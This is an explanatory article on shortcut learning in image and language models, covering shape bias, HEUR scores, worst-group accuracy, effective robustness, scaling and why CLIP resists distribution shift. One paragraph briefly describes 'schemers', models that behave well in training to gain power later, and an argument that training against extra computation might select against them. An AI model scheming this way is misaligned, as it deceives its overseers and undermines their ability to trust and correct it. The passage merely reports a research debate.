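# How Model Size and Training-Data Diversity Change Reliance on Shortcuts

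## What is a shortcut, and how is reliance on it measured?

Shortcut learning is a common failure of neural networks. A network learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data, then makes mistakes when the cue and the right answer don't occur together. One might expect larger networks and more varied training data to fix this. Testing this requires a definition of a shortcut and a way to measure how much a network relies on one.

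*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used software that applies the surface style of one picture to the contents of another to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. People who look at such pictures nearly always go by the outline and answer "cat". ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, gave "tabby cat" as its top answer for the original photograph. For the altered one, it put 63.9% of its probability on "Indian elephant" and most of the rest on the indri, a kind of lemur.

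Language models make a comparable mistake. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested four models on pairs like this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, then among the best language models, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. It behaved as if it were using the lexical-overlap heuristic, which means judging that one sentence follows from another, or means the same, because they share words.

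A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the training distribution (the kind of data the network learned from) but fails when the cue it relies on no longer appears together with the intended feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind, whereas a shortcut works on both. One example in the paper is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

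Networks learn such rules through a training procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step measures the error in the network's answers on a small batch of examples, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce it. The error is the same whether a right answer came from the animal's outline or from its skin. Language models are usually trained this way twice. Pretraining is the first, broad training, which for BERT used general text. Fine-tuning is later training on a narrower task, here using MNLI, a large collection of labeled sentence pairs.

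Counterexamples, the few training examples in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, can teach a network not to rely on it. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Those 261 discourage the heuristic less than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could handle them with another shortcut, "a lone negation means contradiction", and still ignore word order everywhere else.

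Reliance on shortcuts also bears on AI safety. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) compared shortcuts to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, the observation that speakers minimise effort. More generally, one can read shortcuts as a sign that training favours solutions that need little computation. A schemer, the subject of *Scheming AIs* (2023), is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power for its own goals later. Some people argue that a bias towards less computation would select against schemers, because they have to use extra computation on strategy.

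### Why ordinary test accuracy does not expose a shortcut

Researchers usually test a network by splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. A random split preserves every regularity in the data, including accidental ones, so a cue that predicts the label in training predicts it about equally well in the test.

The 2020 paper illustrates this with a toy example. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, going by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on any test set with the same layout, so more test images from the same source would not help to tell them apart. When the experimenters moved the objects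 around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

Moving the objects is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if it is made by modifying existing images, such as by adding noise or artificial fog, and natural if the test uses unmodified images from a different source. Either kind can lower a model's accuracy without showing that a particular shortcut caused the drop.

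Removing the suspect cue is not enough either. In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain shape but almost no texture, and the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed simply because silhouettes looked so different from their training data. A cue-conflict image, which combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, largely avoids this problem. It is closer to a natural picture, and because the two cues point to different answers, the answer shows which cue the model followed. Shortcut reliance here means how far a model's answers follow the shortcut when it conflicts with the intended feature.

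### Four measures

For images the most common measure is shape bias. The 2018 test set has 1,280 cue-conflict images in 16 everyday categories such as cat, clock and truck. The experimenter runs the model on all of them, sets aside every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, and computes

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a model answers by shape on 240 images, by texture on 720, and by neither on another 320. Its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 720), or 25%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1% and human observers 95.9%. The ratio doesn't measure how often the model's answer matches either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model correct by shape on 8% of images and by texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%.

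Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) introduced the corresponding measure for sentence pairs, the HEUR score, in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They fine-tune a model on an ordinary training set, then test it only on pairs that share nearly all their words. The lexical-overlap heuristic gives the right answer for half of these pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

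HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where it is wrong

A lower HEUR score means less reliance on the shortcut. After one pass through MNLI, BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, got 97.3% of the first half right and 3.6% of the second, so its HEUR score was 97.3 − 3.6 = 93.7. Its accuracy on MNLI's held-out pairs was a respectable 83.8%, which did not reveal this reliance.

A low HEUR score does not by itself mean that a model has understood the sentences, since random guessing would score about zero. After six passes, BERT-base had accuracies of 62.0% and 43.5%, for a HEUR score of 18.5. That is a big improvement, but a good part of it comes from a 35-point drop in accuracy on pairs the model used to get right, so the difference is best read alongside the two accuracies.

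Worst-group accuracy works for any cue that the experimenter can label. It divides the test data into groups, one for each combination of the right answer and the cue, and takes the lowest score:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups, of the accuracy within the group.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds for this purpose by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A ResNet-50 reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images and 60.0% on the group where it did worst.

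The average can stay high because the paper weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up only 56 of the 4,795 images, about 1.2%. If accuracy on a group of that size fell from 100% to 60%, the average would drop by less than half a percentage point. More surprisingly, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted these counterexamples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The measure is limited because it requires knowing the misleading cue beforehand, and because a rare group can be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue.

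Effective robustness needs no such knowledge, because it looks only at accuracy before and after a distribution shift. The obvious approach would be to rank models by accuracy on the shifted data, but better models tend to do better on everything. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that goes from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted data and yet loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To take ordinary accuracy out of the comparison, they plotted both accuracies for 78 standard ImageNet models and fitted a line through the points (after rescaling the axes). The line gives the shifted accuracy, β, that one would predict for a standard model with a given ordinary accuracy. Then

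effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data).

On ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set, the line fits the standard models almost perfectly, so a model well above it is behaving differently from the others. CLIP, a family of image models that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, is one example. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. For a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet, the predicted ImageNetV2 score is therefore about 63% and the actual score about 69%, so its effective robustness is roughly 69 − 63 = 6 points.

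Effective robustness is the least direct of the four measures as evidence about shortcuts. It shows that accuracy held up, but not which cue the model stopped using, if any. A model can also score well on it while being less accurate on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that compares neighbouring video frames, yet ResNet-50 models with this training scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than their counterparts without it. The models had lost so much ordinary accuracy that their predicted accuracy on the shifted frames was low.

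### What "scale" can refer to

In the claim that a fault "goes away with scale", "scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the total arithmetic done during training. The three often increase together but don't have to. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in the number of parameters, from 4 billion in the largest previous vision transformer to 22 billion. Compute is the hardest to separate from the other two, because a larger model uses more of it on every training example even when the data stay the same.

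Data diversity is the variety of sources, styles and contexts in a training set, as distinct from its number of examples. Adding a few thousand pictures of cows on beaches, in barns or drawn in pencil would increase a dataset's diversity more than adding another million photographs of cows in pastures, and would also provide counterexamples to the rule "grass means cow".

Experiments show that the distinction is needed, though their results are mixed. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Training on 300 times as many images as ImageNet models usually get did not help one network, whose effective robustness was −0.23 points. Some models trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5 points. The number of training images alone therefore does not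 seem to be what matters for effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned, which they tested mainly on a benchmark of wildlife photographs. They found that the quantity of pretraining data was the main influence on effective robustness and that its variety mattered little. When they cut the number of ImageNet classes to a quarter and quadrupled the images per class, effective robustness did not change. The two results may be compatible, because one concerns models tested without further training and the other concerns fine-tuned models. The number of classes is also only one measure of diversity. A thousand classes of tidy, centred photographs may be less varied, in the ways that affect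 robustness, than a hundred classes shown in every setting and style.

These distinctions make comparisons between published models hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues list five differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier: the size of the training set (400 million images for CLIP), the source of the images, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the loss function, which is the formula that scores errors during training. The most accurate CLIP models also have a different architecture. If CLIP does better on unfamiliar images, any of these differences, or a combination of them, could be the cause. Comparing BERT-base with the larger BERT-large, after fine-tuning both on the same sentence pairs, comes much closer to isolating the effect of the number of parameters, though the larger model has still used more compute.

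## Do larger vision models go by shape instead of texture?

Texture bias is an image classifier's tendency to identify an object by its surface pattern when its outline suggests a different answer. In the cue-conflict experiments of 2018, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22%, compared with 96% for people. The networks tested were small by later standards and were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Texture may be enough to sort a collection of that size. A larger network trained on more varied pictures might be able to learn outlines, and might need them to classify the pictures correctly.

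In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with a wider range of models, some of which, such as CLIP, had learned from far more data. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) summarises the 2021 work as finding that CLIP's training on captioned images raised shape bias in vision transformers but not in convolutional networks, the two main families of image model. Even the CLIP transformers stayed well below the human score. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 passes small filters over the image, so its early layers compare only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and can compare any patch with any other from the first layer onwards.

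### ViT-22B's score of 87%

Djolonga and colleagues pretrained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 21.7 billion parameters, for about three passes over about 4 billion images with labels from a list of 30,000. They then fine-tuned three copies on ImageNet, using images 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The 384-pixel copy had a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. Most earlier models scored between 20% and 30%.

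Each of the three copies also led on a different measure in a broader comparison with people, which used 17 sets of unusual or distorted images from the 2021 work. The 224-pixel copy was the most accurate, the 384-pixel copy had the accuracy closest to people's, and the 560-pixel copy agreed most with people about which images were hard.

ViT-22B did not resemble human vision in every test. In a test of perceptual similarity, people choose which of two distorted versions of an image patch is closer to the original, and a model scores by agreeing with them. A version of ViT-22B that Djolonga and colleagues adapted to very small images scored 64.9, lower than all the models they compared it with. The same network scored 62.3 before any training.

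### Did size cause the increase?

ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in size, training images, labels and architecture, so the gap between 22% and 87% doesn't show how much size contributed. ViT-e, the largest vision transformer before ViT-22B, would be a good control because it has 3.9 billion parameters and was trained on the same images, but Djolonga and colleagues give no score for it in their discussion of shape bias.

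"Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" compares ViT-e with the larger ViT-22B on ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places. With 560-pixel images, the models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (90.7% for ViT-e and 90.6% for ViT-22B), but ViT-22B scored 76.7% on ObjectNet and ViT-e scored 72.5%. The extra parameters therefore came with about four more points of effective robustness, with the data unchanged. This could reflect weaker reliance on some shortcut, but it doesn't show that the shortcut is texture.

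*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) directly compares shape bias across sizes for smaller models. It applies the cue-conflict test to publicly available models from four families. Two families use the ViT architecture and two use ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022. Within each pair, one family learned from images with class labels ("supervised" training) and the other from captioned images, as CLIP did. The table gives their shape bias in per cent.

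| Family | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 35.0 | 39.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | 31.6 | 33.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| CLIP ViT | – | 46.4 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | – | 45.9 | 56.9 | 67.0 |

The supervised ViTs are the best evidence that size matters. All four learned from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and then from ordinary ImageNet, so extra data can't explain the differences in their shape bias. From Small to Huge, parameters increase from 22 million to 632 million and shape bias rises by 22 points. The Huge model also does about 36 times as much computation per image, so the comparison can't separate the effect of parameters from that of compute.

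If shape bias kept rising at the same rate with each doubling of parameters, a supervised ViT with 21.7 billion parameters would have a shape bias of about 80%. This extrapolation is crude, and the trend may not continue, but it suggests that size could account for much of ViT-22B's 87% without any special contribution from its 4 billion training images.

Architecture matters too. A supervised ConvNeXt-Large, with 198 million parameters, has the same shape bias as a ViT-Base with 87 million.

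The effect of CLIP training is less clear. At Base size, the CLIP models score about 7 points higher than their supervised counterparts for ViT and 13 points higher for ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt result goes against the 2021 finding that only transformers benefited, possibly because ConvNeXt is a much newer design than the convolutional networks tested then. At Huge size, the gap shrinks to 1.4 points for ViT and grows to almost 26 for ConvNeXt. Vishniakov and colleagues used Base models trained on 400 million captioned images and Large and Huge models trained on 2 billion, so the increases among the larger CLIP models could come from size, data or both. The supervised models also finished their training on ImageNet, while the CLIP models did not. Some of these differences also make it harder to explain CLIP's accuracy on unfamiliar images.

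Vision-language models connect an image model to a language model and answer questions about pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues asked a range of them to choose the label that best described each cue-conflict image, and found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%. Several used the same CLIP image model with language models of different sizes, and a larger language model had no consistent effect on shape bias. In the LLaVA-NeXT series, the change from the image model's own shape bias was −0.2 points with a language model of 7 billion parameters, −2.7 with 13 billion and −3.9 with 34 billion. In the older LLaVA v1.5 series, it was +1.5 points with 7 billion and +4.2 with 13 billion.

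The wording of the question had a larger effect. Gavrikov and colleagues moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by rewriting the prompt, with little change in accuracy. The image model evidently passes on information about both shape and texture, so for these systems the score partly reflects what the experimenter asked for.

### A small network with a high shape bias

Size isn't necessary for a high score. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained ResNet-50 on pictures that began in poor quality and improved along the course of human eyesight from birth to age 25. They collected measurements of how three abilities mature and turned each into a way of processing the training images:

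- **Acuity:** they blurred the images, strongly at first and then less and less.
- **Colour:** they mixed each image with a grey version of itself, reducing the share of grey over time.
- **Contrast sensitivity:** they split each image into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, deleted the patterns too faint for a person of the simulated age, and put the rest back together.

In the main version of this "diet", one pass through the training set stood for two months of life. All the test images were sharp and in full colour.

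On a dataset of 1.5 million images, ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A version that favoured shape more heavily reached a shape bias of 90%, slightly above ViT-22B's, with less than a hundredth of that model's parameters and less than a thousandth of its training images. But Lu and colleagues found a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy across their settings. An intermediate version with a shape bias of 83% lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The diet also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

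To find out which part of the diet mattered, they trained networks with every combination of the three abilities. Contrast sensitivity alone raised shape bias from 34% to 73%, while blur alone raised it only to 41%. Their explanation is that the strong components of an image mostly carry the overall structure of objects, and the faint ones mostly carry texture. Deleting the faint components early in training makes texture a poor predictor of the label, so the network has to rely on other features.

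The order of the images also mattered. Shuffling the same degraded images, so that their quality no longer improved over the course of training, lowered shape bias. Both training sets had the same variety of images, so variety alone can't account for the full effect.

In the supervised ViT comparison, larger networks have a higher shape bias under ordinary training, but these results show that a small network can also learn to go by shape. ResNet-50's texture bias therefore came from ordinary training, not from a limit on what a network of its size could represent.

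### Correlations that size did not remove

Djolonga and colleagues also studied a correlation with gender, rather than with texture or shape, in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The labels "smiling" and "attractive" are more common for one gender than for the other. The team trained simple classifiers on the features of ViT-22B and four smaller ViTs to predict these labels, then measured demographic parity, which a classifier satisfies if it gives the positive answer equally often for each group. For example, a classifier that called 50% of the women and 40% of the men smiling would miss parity by ten percentage points.

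Scale by itself made no difference to this gap. Djolonga and colleagues' explanation is that an accurate model reproduces the labels, so its gap is about the same as the gap in the data. Dropping the correlation would not make the model more accurate, because the correlation is part of what it has to predict. In contrast, a network that relies on texture makes mistakes on some images, and a better network can avoid them by using shape.

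Size did help with fairness in other ways. When Djolonga and colleagues adjusted the classifiers to keep the gap within a chosen limit, larger models were more accurate at every limit. ViT-22B's accuracy also differed less between women and men. Larger models made fewer mistakes for both groups but preserved the imbalance in the labels.

A similar pattern appears in ordinary photographs with unusual features. ImageNet-X is a set of annotations in which people marked ways that ImageNet pictures depart from the typical, such as an odd pose, an obstructed view or an unexpected texture. Vishniakov and colleagues used it to compute an error ratio:

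error ratio = error rate on images with the feature / error rate on all images.

A ratio of 2 means the model makes mistakes twice as often when the feature is present. Texture had the highest ratio for every model in the main comparison. Across features, the ratio for supervised ViTs was 1.46 at Small size and 1.50 at Huge size, even though shape bias rose by 22 points between them. The Huge model made fewer mistakes overall (its ImageNet accuracy was 87.2%, against 83.1% for the Small model), but its mistakes were just as concentrated on unusual images. CLIP models had lower ratios, between 1.19 and 1.33, which also didn't improve from Base to Huge.

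### What can raise the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it rises when a model gives more shape answers or fewer texture answers. In practice, it often rises because a model gives fewer texture answers.

*FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) presents a vision transformer that works with patches from 8 to 48 pixels wide. Normally each patch size needs its own model, but FlexiViT uses a single set of parameters, trained with randomly chosen patch sizes. Researchers can therefore vary the patch size without changing the parameters or the training data.

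Larger patches gave a higher shape bias. Beyer and colleagues looked at shape and texture accuracy separately and found that the increase came mainly from lower texture accuracy, with little from higher shape accuracy. Suppose a model is right by shape on 30% of images and by texture on 30%, for a shape bias of 50%. If its texture accuracy falls to 15% and its shape accuracy stays the same, its shape bias rises to 30 / 45, or 67%. Larger patches also made FlexiViT worse at its ordinary task, and its accuracy on ImageNet-21K fell from 52.0% with the smallest patches to 45.8% with 40-pixel ones.

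This result implies that the Huge supervised ViT's smaller patches (14 pixels, versus 16 for the other three) should lower its score. Patch size therefore can't explain why it scores highest.

In a more extreme case, Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of the parameters in ImageNet-trained ResNets from 32 bits per number to 2. As precision fell, the networks' ordinary accuracy dropped and their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. Taken at face value, the higher shape-bias scores would mean that damaging a network makes its vision more like human vision.

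Large models are not damaged in this way. The supervised ViTs became more accurate on ImageNet as they grew, and ViT-22B was unusually accurate on distorted images, so their shape bias probably didn't rise only because they recognised less. But the published scores are ratios, without separate accuracies for shape and texture, so they don't show how much of the rise came from better use of shape.

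The images also have faults. The set draws on only ten shape pictures and three texture pictures for each category. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in samples of the images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people can't tell what a texture is supposed to be, a model that fails to name it may not be ignoring texture.

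The scoring procedure also distorts the results. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, but the test counts only a few of them. If a picture has the shape of a cat and the texture of a dog, a network might rank "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. Because "rabbit" is not on the test's list, the answer is scored as correct by shape. When Kim and colleagues counted all the classes, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the right shape for 4% of images and the right texture for 21%, a shape bias of 16%. With the shorter list, the figures were 20% and 30%, a shape bias of 40%. The choice of list alone can therefore move the score by more than the 22 points between the Small and the Huge ViT.

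### Large models on newer tests of shape

The visual-anagram test avoids the ratio. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, built pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator refines both arrangements at once, adjusting the shared pieces until each arrangement looks like its animal. Because the pieces are identical, a model can tell the two pictures apart only by how the pieces are arranged.

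The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both pictures:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs.

Random guessing would score about 1 in 81, or 1.2%. Ignoring texture does not by itself raise this score, because a model must recognise the two shapes. As a check, Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that process only small regions of an image at a time. These scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, although the best of them reached 61% accuracy on ImageNet. Clues at the joins between pieces are therefore not enough to solve the test.

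The best of the 86 models came close to the human score. They were vision transformers from three families: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, and SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which learn to match images with text. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%.

The kind of training made a much clearer difference than model size. An ordinary supervised ViT-B/16 got 17 of the 72 pairs right (23.6%). A SigLIP model with the same architecture got 56 right (77.8%), although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). The number of parameters can't explain this gap, but the models differ in both training data and training method, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. A far larger EVA-CLIP model ("giant" size) also scored 77.8%.

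Doshi and colleagues then tested how much two of the transformers relied on distant parts of the image. They stopped each patch in the middle layers of a DINOv2 model from exchanging information with any patch more than one or two places away, and the model's score collapsed. When they blocked the nearby patches instead, the score hardly changed. The low-scoring supervised ViT depended less on distant patches. Both models could compare distant parts of an image, but only DINOv2's training had led it to rely heavily on doing so.

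Shape bias only moderately predicts performance on anagrams. The correlation across the 86 models was 0.64, so one score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on images with swapped textures, the remedy that Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2018, greatly raised shape bias but raised the anagram score little or not at all. Training against tiny adversarial changes to pixels had the same effect. The anagram score also predicted better than shape bias whether a model attends to an object or to its background, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.32 respectively.

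Large models did less well on IllusionBench, in which the parts of a scene together form the outline of an unrelated object. Lu and colleagues measured how often each model named the hidden shape:

| Model | Hidden shape named (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7 |
| ResNet-50, swapped textures | 14.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 15.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.5 |
| ViT-L | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2 |
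| ResNet-50, developmental diet | 36.2 |

The prompts for the two chatbots explicitly asked for the shape. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so their scores are weak evidence about today's frontier models. The comparison is more informative about the diet, because its high shape bias carried over to a different kind of test, while the high shape bias produced by swapping textures mostly did not.

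REFINED-BIAS, the test that Kim and colleagues designed to replace the cue-conflict images, also casts doubt on the original finding about small networks. Its 6,000 images cover 20 categories, half of them easiest to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as strawberries. The test measures how well a model uses each cue when the image presents that cue clearly. The score for each image is 1 divided by the correct label's position in the model's full ranking, so first place earns 1 and fourth place earns 0.25. Averaging these scores separately over the shape and texture images gives the model's shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity.

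On REFINED-BIAS, ResNet-50 was almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, with texture making up 49% of the total. On the cue-conflict images, 77% of its answers had gone to texture. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because REFINED-BIAS doesn't set the cues against each other in one image. A network could be equally good at using both and still follow texture when they disagree. But the REFINED-BIAS result weakens the claim that small networks can barely use shape.

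On the new test, all the DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models (the latter are public reproductions of CLIP) had a statistically significant preference for shape, although the OpenCLIP models had shown no clear preference on the cue-conflict images. Within both families, the models with higher ImageNet accuracy were more sensitive to both shape and texture. This is weak evidence because there were only a few models in each family, but it suggests that better models don't become less sensitive to texture as they learn shape.

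The claim that larger vision models go by shape instead of texture is therefore only partly supported. With the training data fixed, larger supervised networks follow shape more often when the two cues conflict, and the increase is too large and regular to dismiss. It is much less certain that they also perceive whole shapes better. Doshi and colleagues did not test ViT-22B, and the largest difference they found between comparable models was between two of the same size.

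## Why does CLIP hold up better when the test images change?

CLIP learned from captioned web images. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Comparing the two lists gives a similarity score. Each training step takes a batch of image–caption pairs and adjusts both networks so that every image scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. This kind of objective is a contrastive loss.

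CLIP can then sort images into categories without labelled examples of them. For ImageNet, the experimenter writes a prompt such as "a photo of a tabby cat" for each of the 1,000 classes, and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose prompt is most similar to it.

CLIP models lose about half as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as most models trained on ImageNet. Years of work on training methods had produced no comparable improvement on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. CLIP might rely less on shortcuts because it learned from images of objects in more settings and styles. But it also differs from earlier models in its size and training method, and its training data might include images like those in the tests.

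### Ruling out four of five causes

Fang and colleagues separately tested whether each of the five differences they had listed between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier could explain CLIP's robustness. They compared models by effective robustness, which is a model's height above the line fitted to ImageNet models. They used ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and three other test sets. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

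Earlier experiments had already made it unlikely that the number of images was the cause. Taori and colleagues had found that training on random fractions of ImageNet, which have the same mix of images as the full set, did not change effective robustness, and Miller and colleagues found the same in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The number of CLIP's training images can therefore help explain its accuracy, but not why it lies above the line. The OpenAI team had also found that CLIP's effective robustness did not depend on its architecture or number of parameters.

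To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures come from Flickr, so they looked up the titles, descriptions and tags that users had posted with them. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has text for 463,622 training images, and for 94% of them the text includes the name of the class. The researchers trained one ResNet-50 on these images with the captions, as in CLIP, and another as an ordinary classifier with the labels. On most of the test sets, both kinds of model lay on about the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so captions alone are not enough to produce CLIP's robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

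A second experiment showed that a model can match CLIP's robustness with almost no use of language. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as ordinary labels for 1.7 million images. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. On the changed images, the classifier averaged 18.8% and the CLIP model 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

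More than a hundred prompt variations were tested on a trained CLIP model, including some with random words around the class name. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Models pretrained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, using SimCLR and similar methods, had little or no effective robustness, which left the source of the images as the remaining possible explanation.

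The YFCC experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that a contrastive loss helps when the images are varied enough, because SimCLR also uses one. The elimination is also less certain because the experiment's models were weak, with ImageNet accuracies below 40%.

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) addressed both gaps in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. They assembled JANuS, a collection of images of 100 ImageNet classes from four sources, with a label and a caption for every image. Ordinary classification loss and CLIP's loss gave similar accuracy on small training sets, but ordinary classification was more robust on larger ones. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary classification loss on 2.4 million images was about as accurate and robust on the 100 classes as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model. The comparison favours the smaller training set, because all of its images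 were chosen for those 100 classes. Still, it shows that a network can reach CLIP's robustness on these tests without captions, a contrastive loss or hundreds of millions of images.

Feuer and colleagues found that architecture, number of parameters and amount of data also affected average accuracy on changed images, so they disagree with Fang and colleagues' claim that the source of the data explains almost everything. For example, VGG-16 (2014) and VOLO-D5 (2021) both learned only from ImageNet's 1.2 million images, but VGG-16 classified 25% of the sketches correctly and VOLO-D5 55%, averaged over three sets of classes. More parameters usually helped, but could reduce robustness when there were only about 120,000 training images.

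This disagreement comes partly from the use of different measures. Average accuracy, unlike effective robustness, also rises when a model improves in general. But Feuer and colleagues also report that some newer architectures fall off the old trend line even when trained on the same data, so the source of the images can't fully explain the results for those models.

### Does more varied data help?

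Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to "the more diverse training distribution". Their experiments show that models trained on YFCC are more robust than models trained on ImageNet, but the two sets of images differ in many ways besides diversity.

The JANuS experiments come closer to separating variety from quantity. A ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ordinary ImageNet averaged 50.5% accuracy on the changed images of the 100 classes. Trained on about the same number of images from several JANuS sources, it averaged 65.5%, even though its accuracy on ordinary test images was lower (90.8%, against 95.6%). Adding ImageNet-21K to ordinary ImageNet gave about ten times as many images but raised the average only to 53.8%. The JANuS images were all of the 100 tested classes, which could account for some of their advantage, but one would expect that to raise accuracy on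 ordinary test images too, and it did not.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues found in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) that adding more data sources does not always help. They trained CLIP models on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned images, including YFCC and a sample from LAION, a public collection gathered from web pages. No source was best on every test. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave about the same effective robustness.

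They then trained models on 15 million images, half from YFCC and half from LAION. On each test, the mixture's robustness fell between that of the two sources. Using all 30 million images from both sources gave the same result, and changing the proportions moved the models smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

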